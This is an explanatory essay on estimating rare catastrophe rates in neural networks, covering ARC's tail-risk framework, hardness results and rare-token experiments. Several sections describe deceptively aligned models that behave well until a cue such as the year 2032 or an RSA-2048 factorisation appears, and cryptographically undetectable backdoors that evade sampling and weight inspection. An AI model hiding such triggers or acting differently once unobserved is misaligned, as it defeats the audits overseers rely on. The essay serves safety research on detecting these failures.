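# Tail-Risk Estimation Guarantees Stated Relative to a Training Process

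## What a tail-risk guarantee promises, and what the training process adds

Tail-risk estimation means working out how often a neural network will do something catastrophic when that happens too rarely to measure by running the network and counting. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights, which a training algorithm sets through many small corrections on example data. These corrections improve the network's results on average but do almost nothing to correct behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs, and a widely used system may well receive that many.

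An estimator is an efficient algorithm that outputs a guess of the catastrophe rate. Ideally it comes with a guarantee, a proved bound on how wrong the guess can be. The strongest provable bound depends on whether the estimator has only the finished weights or also some information about the training run that produced them.

### The engineering assistant

The usual illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. Its example is a powerful engineering assistant $M$, which takes a project description $x$ and returns a suggested action $M(x)$. Its developers want useful plans and never, on any input, the design of a doomsday device. Suppose they have a catastrophe detector $C$, a function that returns 1 for an action that would cause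 large-scale harm and 0 for any other, and suppose they have fixed a distribution $D$ of project descriptions. The tail probability is then

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\right].$$

Both $C$ and $D$ limit what this number means. Nobody yet knows how to build a fully satisfactory detector. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that the developers trust, with extra time to examine each action and permission to question $M$ about it. Such a detector may be unable to recognise some catastrophes, which $p$ would then exclude. It may also mistake harmless actions for catastrophes, and if it does so more often than a dangerous system takes a catastrophic action, $p$ will not separate dangerous systems from safe ones.

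For $D$, the inputs that matter are those the system will receive in use, which may look quite unlike the ones developers have. One remedy is to take a red team, people whose job is to provoke failures, and let $D$ be their whole procedure for producing inputs. Then $p$ is the chance that the procedure succeeds on a given try, even if it has never succeeded so far. This would still miss some failures, such as the Alignment Research Center's example of a system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve one day. If the red team cannot produce that solution, $p$ under their procedure is practically zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would not help.

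### Why counting fails

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ inputs from $D$, run the network on each, and report the fraction that $C$ flags. Each draw gives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the standard error of the fraction is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a rare event, the error matters relative to $p$, and that ratio is about $1/\sqrt{pn}$. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes about $100/p$ draws, which is ten million when $p$ is one in 100,000 and a hundred trillion when $p$ is one in a trillion.

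Suppose an auditor can check only 10,000 outputs. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is $(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.905, if $p = 10^{-5}$, and 0.99999999 if $p = 10^{-12}$. In either case the auditor will most likely see no catastrophes and report zero, and that result shifts the odds between the two values by a factor of only about 1.1. It does show, with 95 per cent confidence, that $p$ is below roughly 3 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, though, a network with $p = 10^{-5}$ would cause around 10,000 catastrophes, while one with $p = 10^{-12}$ would very probably cause none.

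An estimator that does better than sampling has to get its information from something other than counted failures, and the natural source is the network's internal structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a toy example. Suppose $C$ returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Then $p = (10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Estimating $p$ by sampling $C$ would take roughly $10^{18}$ draws. Estimating the conditions one at a time takes far fewer, since three million draws would give about one hit per condition and a few tens of millions would be enough for a reasonable estimate. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, $p$ would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher.

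### The guarantee in symbols

A promise about an estimator is a statement with quantifiers, the "for every" and "there exists" of mathematics. To make it precise one has to settle which networks it covers, what it averages over, how it measures error and how much computation the estimator may use. Write $M_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $p(\theta)$ for its tail probability and $G$ for the estimator, and hold $C$ and $D$ fixed. A worst-case guarantee of accuracy within a factor of two is

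$$\exists\, G \;\; \forall\, \theta: \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(\theta) \,\le\, G(\theta) \,\le\, 2\,p(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{Time}(G(\theta)) \le \mathrm{poly}(|\theta|).$$

The guarantee requires a single estimator to get within a factor of two for every setting of the weights, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their number. Because the estimator $G$ is fixed before the weights $\theta$ are chosen, the guarantee must hold even if someone studies $G$ and picks $\theta$ to defeat it. Accurate estimation in this sense is at least NP-hard, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

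Not every promise about all weights is out of reach, however. *Competing with sampling* uses a gentler measure of error, scaled to the variance of a single draw. Leaving out some extra help that ARC allows the estimator, it is

$$\left(G(\theta,\varepsilon) - p(\theta)\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, p(\theta)\,(1-p(\theta)), \qquad \mathrm{Time} \le O\!\left(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\right),$$

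where $\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)$ is the cost of one run of network and detector together. Plain sampling with $n = 1/\varepsilon^2$ draws already achieves this for every $\theta$, on average over its own draws, because the right-hand side is just the squared standard error from above. ARC conjectures that an estimator working from structure can always match it (the matching sampling principle). The barrier, then, stands in front of accuracy relative to $p$ itself, deep in the tail and at an affordable cost.

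It is debatable how much relative accuracy safety requires. The Alignment Research Center thinks rough estimates might be enough. It argues that catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system will hardly ever take one by accident, whereas a system that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe will do so far more often. The estimator would only have to detect that the system makes that choice under some conditions. I see no reason in this argument to expect the difference in frequency to remain if the detector $C$ raises many false alarms, so the argument depends on $C$ more than it first appears.

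### Why researchers considered worst-case weights

Deceptive alignment is the reason to want a guarantee that covers the worst possible weights, even though ordinary training has no adversary choosing them. A deceptively aligned network behaves well in training because that serves some other end, and behaves differently once a cue in the input indicates that training is over. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) used the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who never thought of putting that date in a prompt would see nothing wrong. Adversarial training, in which a red team searches for bad inputs and developers retrain the network on the ones it finds, can miss such inputs for the same reason. Estimation might still work in these cases, because even a deceptive system that is very good at telling tests from real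 use should occasionally confuse the two, and those mistakes raise $p$ slightly.

ARC has compared such a network to one with a backdoor, a planted change that alters the network's behaviour on inputs containing a secret trigger but leaves it almost unchanged on ordinary inputs. The trigger corresponds to the cue for deceptive behaviour. Because no attacker writes the weights in deceptive alignment, as one does in the backdoor setting, ARC's researchers model the training process as the adversary so that they can carry results from one setting to the other.

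Modeling training as an adversary is pessimistic, as theorists who do it recognize. An adversary without limits always wins, and any limit a theorist imposes may not hold for real training. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, has no secret key and is unlikely to produce a precise cryptographic construction by accident. But trained networks are already very hard to read even though nobody tried to make them so, and ordinary training could produce a milder form of concealment.

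A training-relative guarantee assumes that the weights come from a fixed training algorithm $T$ rather than being arbitrary. The algorithm turns a seed $s$ (the random bits used for the starting weights and the choice of data) into weights $\theta = T(s)$. The guarantee either covers only networks produced this way or lets the estimator use information about the training run. The Alignment Research Center argues, as a kind of existence proof, that training created whatever structure makes a network dangerous, so a computation no larger than training had the relevant information at some point. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, adds that an adversary could scramble finished weights so thoroughly that no efficient observer would learn anything from them beyond the network's inputs and outputs. The account proposes watching training instead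 and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

### What estimators achieve from the weights alone

The baseline for estimators without such information is an experiment on small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025), Wu and Hilton replaced the catastrophe with an event they could count, in which the model picks one particular token (a word or word fragment) as its next output on a random input. They used transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal digits, scraps of Python code ending in a colon, and random English words. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

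The reference values for the true probabilities came from brute force, running $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion. The estimators were limited to roughly $2^{16}$ runs, about 65,000, in which plain sampling would produce even the most common target tokens less than once on average. The reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

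Two of their four methods use importance sampling. The estimator draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, under which the target output is more likely, and corrects for the change by weighting each hit:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

The first version, ITGIS, uses gradients to estimate how much each token in each position raises the model's score for the target, and samples the helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second, MHIS, takes a random walk through complete inputs and favours those with a high target score, so it can account for effects that depend on several tokens together.

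The other two methods use activation extrapolation and need no hits. Gaussian Logit Difference measures how far the target's score falls short of the winning score, fits a bell curve to this shortfall, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the shortfall falls to zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's last internal state on $n$ inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives $n^2$ artificial states, and the estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

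Both importance samplers beat QLD, which in turn beat the bell curve. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the bell curve as barely better than the best constant guess. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger. Wu and Hilton concluded that importance sampling outperforms activation extrapolation and that both outperform naive sampling. This disappointed ARC because activation extrapolation is closer to the kind of method it hopes will work. ARC responds with a case where search must fail, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit summary. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling returns zero, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$. The experiment included no such case. It also used only inputs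 with independent tokens and outputs one token long, which are far simpler than a plan for causing harm.

The ranking has since become less secure. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted all estimates with a fitted curve. Fitting it required the true probabilities, which no auditor would have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to the same models and distributions with a score that stays finite at zero and needs no curve. The importance samplers often collapsed to zero on the rarest tokens. QLD did not, but it overestimated, most of all in the deepest part of the tail. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones inside the model's activation space. Its estimates were closest to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.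 It beat QLD on the one- and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, and lost to QLD when underestimates were penalized much more. The heavier penalty on underestimates seems more natural for a safety audit, and it favored QLD despite its bias.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the question and treats the answer as random. It steers a model's activations to get an unsafe version, then samples from that version and reweights the samples, which lets it estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies whole passages from TinyStories, a small story-writing model, that have unusual values of measures such as a readability index. ARC has turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than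 sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers) with random, untrained weights. For these networks, an estimator that draws no samples beats sampling both in theory and in experiments. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on the paper's algorithms, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The paper's method does not transfer directly to trained networks, because it relies on knowing the distribution the weights came from.

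### Some cryptographic vocabulary

The negative results about estimators that see only weights draw on three ideas from cryptography.

Two random sources $X$ and $Y$ are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient test can tell their outputs apart noticeably better than by guessing. Formally, for every polynomial-time algorithm $A$,

$$\left|\Pr[A(X_\lambda)=1] - \Pr[A(Y_\lambda)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

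where $\lambda$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a key, and $\mathrm{negl}$ is a function that shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^k$ for every $k$. The two sources can still be very different. A pseudorandom generator might stretch 256 random bits into a million, so that it reaches only a minute fraction of all million-bit strings, and its output would still pass every efficient test for randomness. An estimator is itself an efficient algorithm. If dangerous and safe networks are indistinguishable, it must give nearly the same spread of answers on both.

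A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Cryptographers assume SHA-256 behaves this way. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so results that rely on them are conditional. A proof that they exist would settle the P versus NP question.

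A *digital signature* scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Someone with only the public key cannot forge a signature for a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function. A network could have the checking procedure built into its weights and treat a valid signature in the input as a trigger. Undetectable backdoors are based on this idea.

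### Four information regimes

Each of these constructions is secure only if the other side has not seen certain information. Someone who holds the signing key can find the trigger immediately, and someone who watched the attacker install the backdoor may be able to as well. Guarantees for tail-risk estimators therefore depend on how much the estimator receives beyond the finished weights. In every regime, the estimator also receives the input distribution $D$ and the detector $C$.

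| Regime | What the estimator receives | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The weights $\theta$ | Analysis of the finished network, with no grounds for ruling out any setting of the weights |
| Known training distribution | $\theta$, the training algorithm $T$, and the distribution of seeds and data, but not the seed of this run | Treating the network as a typical product of $T$, with error averaged over seeds |
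| Transcript | $\theta$, $T$, the actual seed and data, and every intermediate state of the weights | Following structure as it enters the weights and building the estimate step by step |
| Reference model | $\theta$ and a second network, trusted to be free of the failure | Looking for differences between two networks in place of judging one by itself |

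## Why no efficient estimator can cover every set of weights

An estimator that receives only the finished weights faces two obstacles. The first, from complexity theory, is that a network can encode a logical formula whose solutions nobody knows how to count efficiently. The second, from cryptography, is that researchers have constructed networks with a hidden failure that no efficient test can detect. They rest on different assumptions, and restricting a guarantee to trained networks weakens the first obstacle much more than the second.

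### Networks that encode formulas

The complexity argument, as the Alignment Research Center sets it out, starts with 3-CNF formulas. A 3-CNF is a set of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of at most three variables or negated variables. Its example has three clauses and five variables:

$$F = (x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee x_4)\wedge(\neg x_2 \vee x_3 \vee \neg x_5)\wedge(x_2 \vee \neg x_4 \vee x_5).$$

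Five true-or-false variables have 32 possible assignments. Each clause fails on four of them, because it fails only when its three variables take one particular pattern, and the other two variables are free. No assignment fails two clauses, since any two clauses contain some variable with opposite signs. So 12 assignments fail and 20 satisfy $F$, and a random assignment satisfies it with probability 5/8.

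Counting by hand soon becomes impractical, because $n$ variables have $2^n$ assignments. Deciding whether a 3-CNF has any satisfying assignment is called 3-SAT. An efficient method for solving 3-SAT on every formula could also be used to solve every other problem in NP efficiently, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Counting the satisfying assignments is called #3-SAT.

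A small network can compute $F$, using one perceptron for each clause and one more to combine the results. A perceptron outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The first clause of $F$ holds exactly when $x_1 - x_3 + x_4 \ge 0$, so one perceptron can check it. The final perceptron adds up the results for all the clauses and outputs 1 if every clause holds. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) used an encoding with this structure.

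Now let the detector $C$ mark an output of 1 as catastrophic, and let $D$ pick assignments uniformly at random. Writing $\theta_F$ for the weights that encode $F$, and $\#F$ for the number of satisfying assignments, the tail probability is

$$p(\theta_F) = \frac{\#F}{2^n}.$$

Suppose an estimator $G$ is always within a factor of two of $p$. If $F$ has no satisfying assignment, then $p = 0$ and $G$ must return 0. If $F$ has at least one, then $p \ge 2^{-n}$ and $G$ must return at least $2^{-n-1}$. Checking whether the answer is zero therefore solves 3-SAT. The same argument works for any fixed factor, which is why #3-SAT is hard even to approximate. Allowing random bits and a small chance of error does not help, because the estimator would still give an efficient randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, and most complexity theorists think none exists.

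Exact answers are harder still to compute. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The result covers networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The proof turns a formula into a network with exactly as many unsafe inputs as the formula has satisfying assignments.

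The problem remains for simpler networks. Developers often quantize a network, which means storing its numbers at low precision. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), the 3-SAT argument still applies to quantized networks, so verifying that one never violates a stated property remains NP-hard. For a richer language of properties, verification becomes PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even for ReLU networks only four units wide, checking that every input gives an acceptable output is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for "every input" questions. If the network may run on its own output any number of times, even approximating its worst output is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in general. These results bear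 on tail estimation because they concern whether any catastrophic input exists, but they do not address how often catastrophic outputs occur.

The NP-hardness result has two large gaps. First, it applies only when $p$ is very small, because sampling can estimate larger values. A formula with 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, for example, has $p$ of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Second, it is a worst-case result. Unless P equals NP, every efficient estimator fails on some formula, but the theorem does not identify that formula or show that anyone would encounter it.

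### What makes a backdoor undetectable

Cryptography can be used to plant failures in a model that someone can later trigger on demand. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has set aside, but this reveals little about inputs that almost never occur. The firm might have kept a secret way to change a rejected application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

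Their definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two algorithms, the honest training procedure Train and an algorithm called Backdoor. Backdoor returns a classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input that the classifier labels the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers from the two algorithms are computationally indistinguishable.

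The definition has two versions, which differ in the distinguishing test's access to the classifier. In *white-box* undetectability, the test gets a complete description of the classifier, including every weight. In *black-box* undetectability, it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Both terms refer to the detector's access, not the attacker's. Plain sampling uses only black-box access, while an estimator that analyses a network's structure needs white-box access.

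Goldwasser and colleagues prove three main results:

| Honest training procedure | What the test sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficient procedure | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | All the weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | All the weights | The planted clique problem is hard |

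A random Fourier features classifier has one hidden layer of cosine units. The procedure picks that layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on them. The planted clique problem is to tell a random graph from one in which somebody has connected every node in a hidden group to every other.

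The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure, but someone who reads the weights may be able to detect a backdoor. Even so, they cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Importance sampling would therefore miss the backdoor, as in the Alignment Research Center's hash example. An estimator that analyses the classifier's structure might still recognise a rare condition in the weights and calculate how often it holds, without finding an input that meets it.

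Only the white-box results limit that kind of estimator, and they cover far simpler training. In both, the attacker tampers only with the random bits used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because developers normally train a network much further by gradient descent after choosing its starting weights. They leave open whether a white-box backdoor can survive that further training. Later work, including *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks and to language models, but it relies on stronger assumptions and its constructions are too inefficient to use.

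### From indistinguishability to estimator error

To see what this means for tail estimation, take two families of networks that no efficient test can tell apart, even with all the weights. Let $P$ be the distribution of weights in the clean family and $B$ the distribution in the family with hidden failures. Any efficient estimator $G$ gives rise to a test: run $G$ on the weights and output 1 if the answer is at least some threshold $t$. Since no efficient test separates the families,

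$$\left|\Pr_{\theta\sim P}[G(\theta)\ge t]-\Pr_{\theta\sim B}[G(\theta)\ge t]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

This is true for any threshold, so $G$ produces almost the same spread of answers on both families.

Suppose next that the tail probabilities differ. Every clean network has $p(\theta)\le a$, every network in the other family has $p(\theta)\ge b$, and $b$ is more than four times $a$. An answer within a factor of two is then at most $2a$ for a clean network and at least $b/2$ for one with a hidden failure, and these ranges do not overlap. Setting $t=b/2$ gives

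$$\Pr_P[G\text{ is right}]+\Pr_B[G\text{ is right}]\;\le\;\Pr_P[G<t]+\Pr_B[G\ge t]\;\le\;1+\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

An estimator that is right on 99 per cent of clean networks is therefore right on at most about 1 per cent of networks in the other family. One that does equally well on both families is wrong at least half the time on each. The proof does not depend on how $G$ works, so the same limit applies to mechanistic estimators.

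The two families must be hard to tell apart but have different distributions of weights. The weights determine $p(\theta)$, so if the families had nearly the same distribution of weights, they would also have nearly the same distribution of tail probabilities, and being unable to tell them apart would not force $G$ to make errors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs. If that holds for an observer who sees every weight, honestly trained networks must have nearly the same distribution of tail probabilities as the backdoored ones, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing where the failures are. Making a backdoor harder to detect in this sense therefore does not make $p$ harder to estimate.

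The theorems about backdoors do not establish how far $p$ differs between the two families under a given $D$, but the difference is known in a simpler example. The Alignment Research Center considers a distribution of functions on $N$ possible inputs, where half the functions always return 0, half return 1 on exactly one input, and telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard. Any pseudorandom generator yields families much like these, and a network can represent them because perceptron networks can compute any Boolean circuit. The tail probability is either 0 or $1/N$, and ARC considers the average, $1/(2N)$, a reasonable estimate. Under the factor-of-two standard, that estimate just passes on every function that returns 1 on an input, but fails on every function that always returns 0, where only an estimate of 0 is acceptable.

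### What sampling rules out

Sampling limits how far this argument can go. Consider the test that draws one input $x$ from $D$, runs the network on it and outputs whatever $C$ returns. Averaged over the networks in a family, this test outputs 1 with a probability equal to the family's mean tail probability. If the families are indistinguishable, then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}[p(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim B}[p(\theta)]\right|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

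The test only has to run the network, so the inequality holds for black-box undetectability too. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly observe that if Train produces accurate classifiers, backdoored inputs must have vanishing density in the data distribution.

If $b$ is more than four times $a$, the gap $b-a$ is more than three quarters of $b$. That gap is negligible, so $a$ and $b$ must be too. Indistinguishability therefore rules out only accuracy relative to $p$, and only when $p$ is smaller than every fixed inverse power of the network's size. It does not rule out an estimator whose absolute error is one in a million, or any such inverse power.

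It also does not rule out the weaker standard in the Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle, which allows a squared error of $\varepsilon^2p(1-p)$. An estimator that always returns zero has squared error $p^2$, which meets this standard whenever $p\le\varepsilon^2(1-p)$, or roughly when $p$ is below one over the number of samples. It has no error when $p$ is zero, so it passes on both families. The Center's version for all weights is also easier to satisfy because it gives the estimator a helpful explanation without requiring that anyone can find it efficiently.

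### A 128-bit trigger

Suppose every input contains a 128-bit field that $D$ fills at random. Networks in the clean family never fail, while those in the other family fail only when the field contains one secret string, so their tail probability is $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$. A trillion draws would include that string with probability about $3\times10^{-27}$. If the families are indistinguishable, no efficient estimator can get the ratio right on both.

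This failure hardly matters when inputs come from $D$, because a trillion uses a day for a hundred years would cause about $10^{-22}$ catastrophes on average. Relative accuracy also becomes possible again if networks in both families fail on one input in a trillion for some unrelated reason. The trigger then barely changes the failure rate, so the same estimate is accurate for both families.

Shorter secrets are more worrying. A 40-bit trigger has a probability of about $9\times10^{-13}$, so a trillion uses would cause roughly one catastrophe. An auditor who could run the network a few trillion times would probably find the trigger. But if the secret can only be found by trying strings one by one, an estimator with a budget of 65,000 runs has almost no chance of telling the families apart. In the theorems, "negligible" describes the limit as the security parameter grows, but in practice a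 small budget can leave an estimator unable to detect failures common enough to matter in heavy use.

The situation also changes if someone knows the secret string. Suppose that person includes it in one message in a million, and call the resulting input distribution $D'$. Under $D'$, the tail probability is 0 in the clean family and $10^{-6}$ in the other. The estimator cannot draw from $D'$ without the string, so the sampling test above is no longer available to it. Write $p'$ for the tail probability under $D'$ and $\delta$ for the difference between the families' mean values of $p'$. Because $G$ gives nearly the same answers on both families,

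$$\mathbb{E}_P\left|G-p'\right|+\mathbb{E}_B\left|G-p'\right|\;\ge\;\delta-\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

On at least one family, the average absolute error is about $\delta/2$ or more. If every message contained the string, $\delta$ would be 1 and the estimates would carry no information about the risk.

The same problem arises when the detector takes a lot of computation. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a training procedure that guarantees its classifiers have no adversarial examples, meaning no input whose answer flips after a slight change. If that procedure has an undetectable backdoor, there is a second classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the first, but which has an adversarial example near every input. The fraction of vulnerable inputs is 0 for the first classifier and 1 for the second. Sampling inputs does not reveal this difference, because checking whether a single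 input is vulnerable means searching all its neighbours.

A trigger can also defeat estimation without being hidden in the weights, as with the system that waits for someone to solve a cryptographic puzzle. In Paul Christiano's version of this example, which David Matolcsi discusses in his post *Low Probability Estimation*, the trigger is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. Anyone who could read the weights might find and understand the check, but better estimation would not help, because the problem is the choice of $D$.

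### What a restriction to trained networks could remove

NP-hardness means that for each efficient estimator, some formula makes it fail. The cryptographic argument shows how to quickly generate as many networks as we like from either family, knowing which family each one came from, such that the estimator will do badly on typical examples. This argument needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because it relies on one-way functions, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies they exist.

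A guarantee restricted to the typical outputs of one training algorithm $T$ could avoid the NP-hardness barrier. The hardness proof uses weights that encode an arbitrary formula, and a fixed $T$ run on random seeds may never produce most of those weights. A guarantee that holds on average over seeds also allows the estimator to fail on a few unusual networks, much as a simple expression gives the correct average for random 3-CNFs but can be badly wrong on a particular one. The training data must be fixed too, or come from a known distribution. If the guarantee had to hold for every dataset, someone might be able to choose data that makes $T$ encode a hard formula in the weights.

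Averaging over seeds does not remove the cryptographic barrier if the guarantee has to cover every efficient $T$. Under the formal definition, a training algorithm could use part of its seed to choose between the clean family and the one with hidden failures, and the rest to generate the secret. Its typical outputs are then exactly the networks on which the estimator fails in relative terms. One could restrict $T$ further and argue that gradient descent on ordinary data does not produce cryptographic secrets. One could also give the estimator the seed, which in this example contains the secret, but that works only if the seed is an honest record of all the randomness. This condition fails in the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, where the attacker has tampered with the random bits but they still look random.

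Those constructions also cause a problem for a guarantee that covers only honestly trained networks. Even if the guarantee holds for every network that Train produces, an auditor with a backdoored network cannot tell from the weights that the guarantee does not apply. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence of where the weights came from.

It is not settled whether ordinary training creates secrets of this kind. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows, under a strong cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence protects all polynomial-size circuits, even when the attacker is limited to a trigger chosen at random. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that when an attacker plants a backdoor through the training data, reconstructing the trigger condition is computationally no harder than installing it was. The argument assumes that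 the defender has labelled examples of inputs that do and do not activate the backdoor, and can fit models at least as expressive as the attacker's. The paper notes that access to the weights does not by itself supply representative examples of the trigger, and that an attacker can make them difficult to obtain. In practice, they come from red teams or from investigations after an incident. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened would usually have no such examples.

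## Guarantees averaged over random seeds

The smallest weakening of a worst-case guarantee requires the estimator to be accurate on average over networks drawn from a known distribution, rather than on every network. The estimator still receives only the finished weights. Formulas are again the best first example, because the average over random 3-CNFs has an exact expression.

### Random formulas and planted ones

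A clause on three distinct variables holds for 7/8 of all assignments. If its clauses were independent, a formula with $m$ such clauses would hold with probability $(7/8)^m$. This gives 0.67 for the three-clause formula in the previous section. The true value is 0.625, which differs because the clauses share variables.

For formulas drawn at random, however, $(7/8)^m$ is exactly right on average, as the Alignment Research Center points out. Fix one assignment $x$ and draw the clauses at random. Each clause excludes $x$ with probability 1/8, independently of the others, so $x$ survives all of them with probability $(7/8)^m$. The same goes for every other assignment, and therefore

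$$\mathbb{E}_F[p(F)] = \mathbb{E}_x\Pr_F[x \text{ satisfies } F] = (7/8)^m.$$

With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the estimate is $(7/8)^{600} \approx 1.6\times10^{-35}$. Multiplying by the $2^{100}$ possible assignments gives an average of about 0.00002 satisfying assignments per formula. Since the number of solutions is a whole number, at most about two formulas in 100,000 can have any, and the rest have $p = 0$. A formula that does have a solution has $p$ of at least $2^{-100}$, or $7.9\times10^{-31}$, which is about 50,000 times the estimate. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average, but it is not within a factor of two of the true $p$ for any individual formula.

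Now suppose somebody picks a secret assignment first and then draws 600 clauses at random from those that the secret satisfies. This formula has a planted solution, so its $p$ is at least 50,000 times the independence estimate. An estimator's designer who knows about the planting can correct for it without knowing the secret. Consider an assignment that agrees with the secret on $j$ of the 100 variables, and let $q_j = \binom{j}{3}/\binom{100}{3}$ be the chance that a clause's three variables all lie among those $j$. The assignment satisfies a clause with probability $6/7 + q_j/7$, so the expected number of solutions is

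$$\sum_{j=0}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\left(\frac{6}{7}+\frac{q_j}{7}\right)^{600} \approx 7{,}000.$$

The average tail probability is then about $5\times10^{-27}$, more than 300 million times the first estimate. Both calculations are exact averages, but over different populations of formulas. A reference class is the population from which a formula or network is treated as a random draw, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on which one is chosen. The Alignment Research Center considers $(7/8)^m$ reasonable for a formula drawn at random, but very bad for one that some process selected to have many solutions.

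An estimator can also use the formula's structure to narrow the reference class. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated. When it is true, all 20 clauses hold, which multiplies the estimate by $(8/7)^{20}$, or about 14. When it is false, each of the 20 clauses needs at least one of its other two literals to be true, which multiplies the estimate by $(6/7)^{20}$, or about 0.05. Averaging the two cases raises the estimate sevenfold. ARC combines many such corrections by linear regression, which amounts to choosing a new reference class, the formulas produced by flipping the sign of every literal at random. This lowers the mean squared error but can produce probability estimates below zero or above one.

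### The matching sampling bound for random weights

For networks, let $P$ be the distribution of the weights and write $\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$ for the average output of the network with weights $\theta$. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, $\mu(\theta)$ is the tail probability. The matching sampling principle for random weights, as the Alignment Research Center applies it, then requires

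$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[(G(\theta,\varepsilon)-\mu(\theta))^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(x)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Time} \le O\!\left(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\right).$$

This is the bound from the first section, averaged over networks, with the output variance replacing $p(1-p)$. Sampling meets it with $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes (runs of the network on a single input). The estimator doesn't need an explanation of the network, because purely random weights have no structure to explain.

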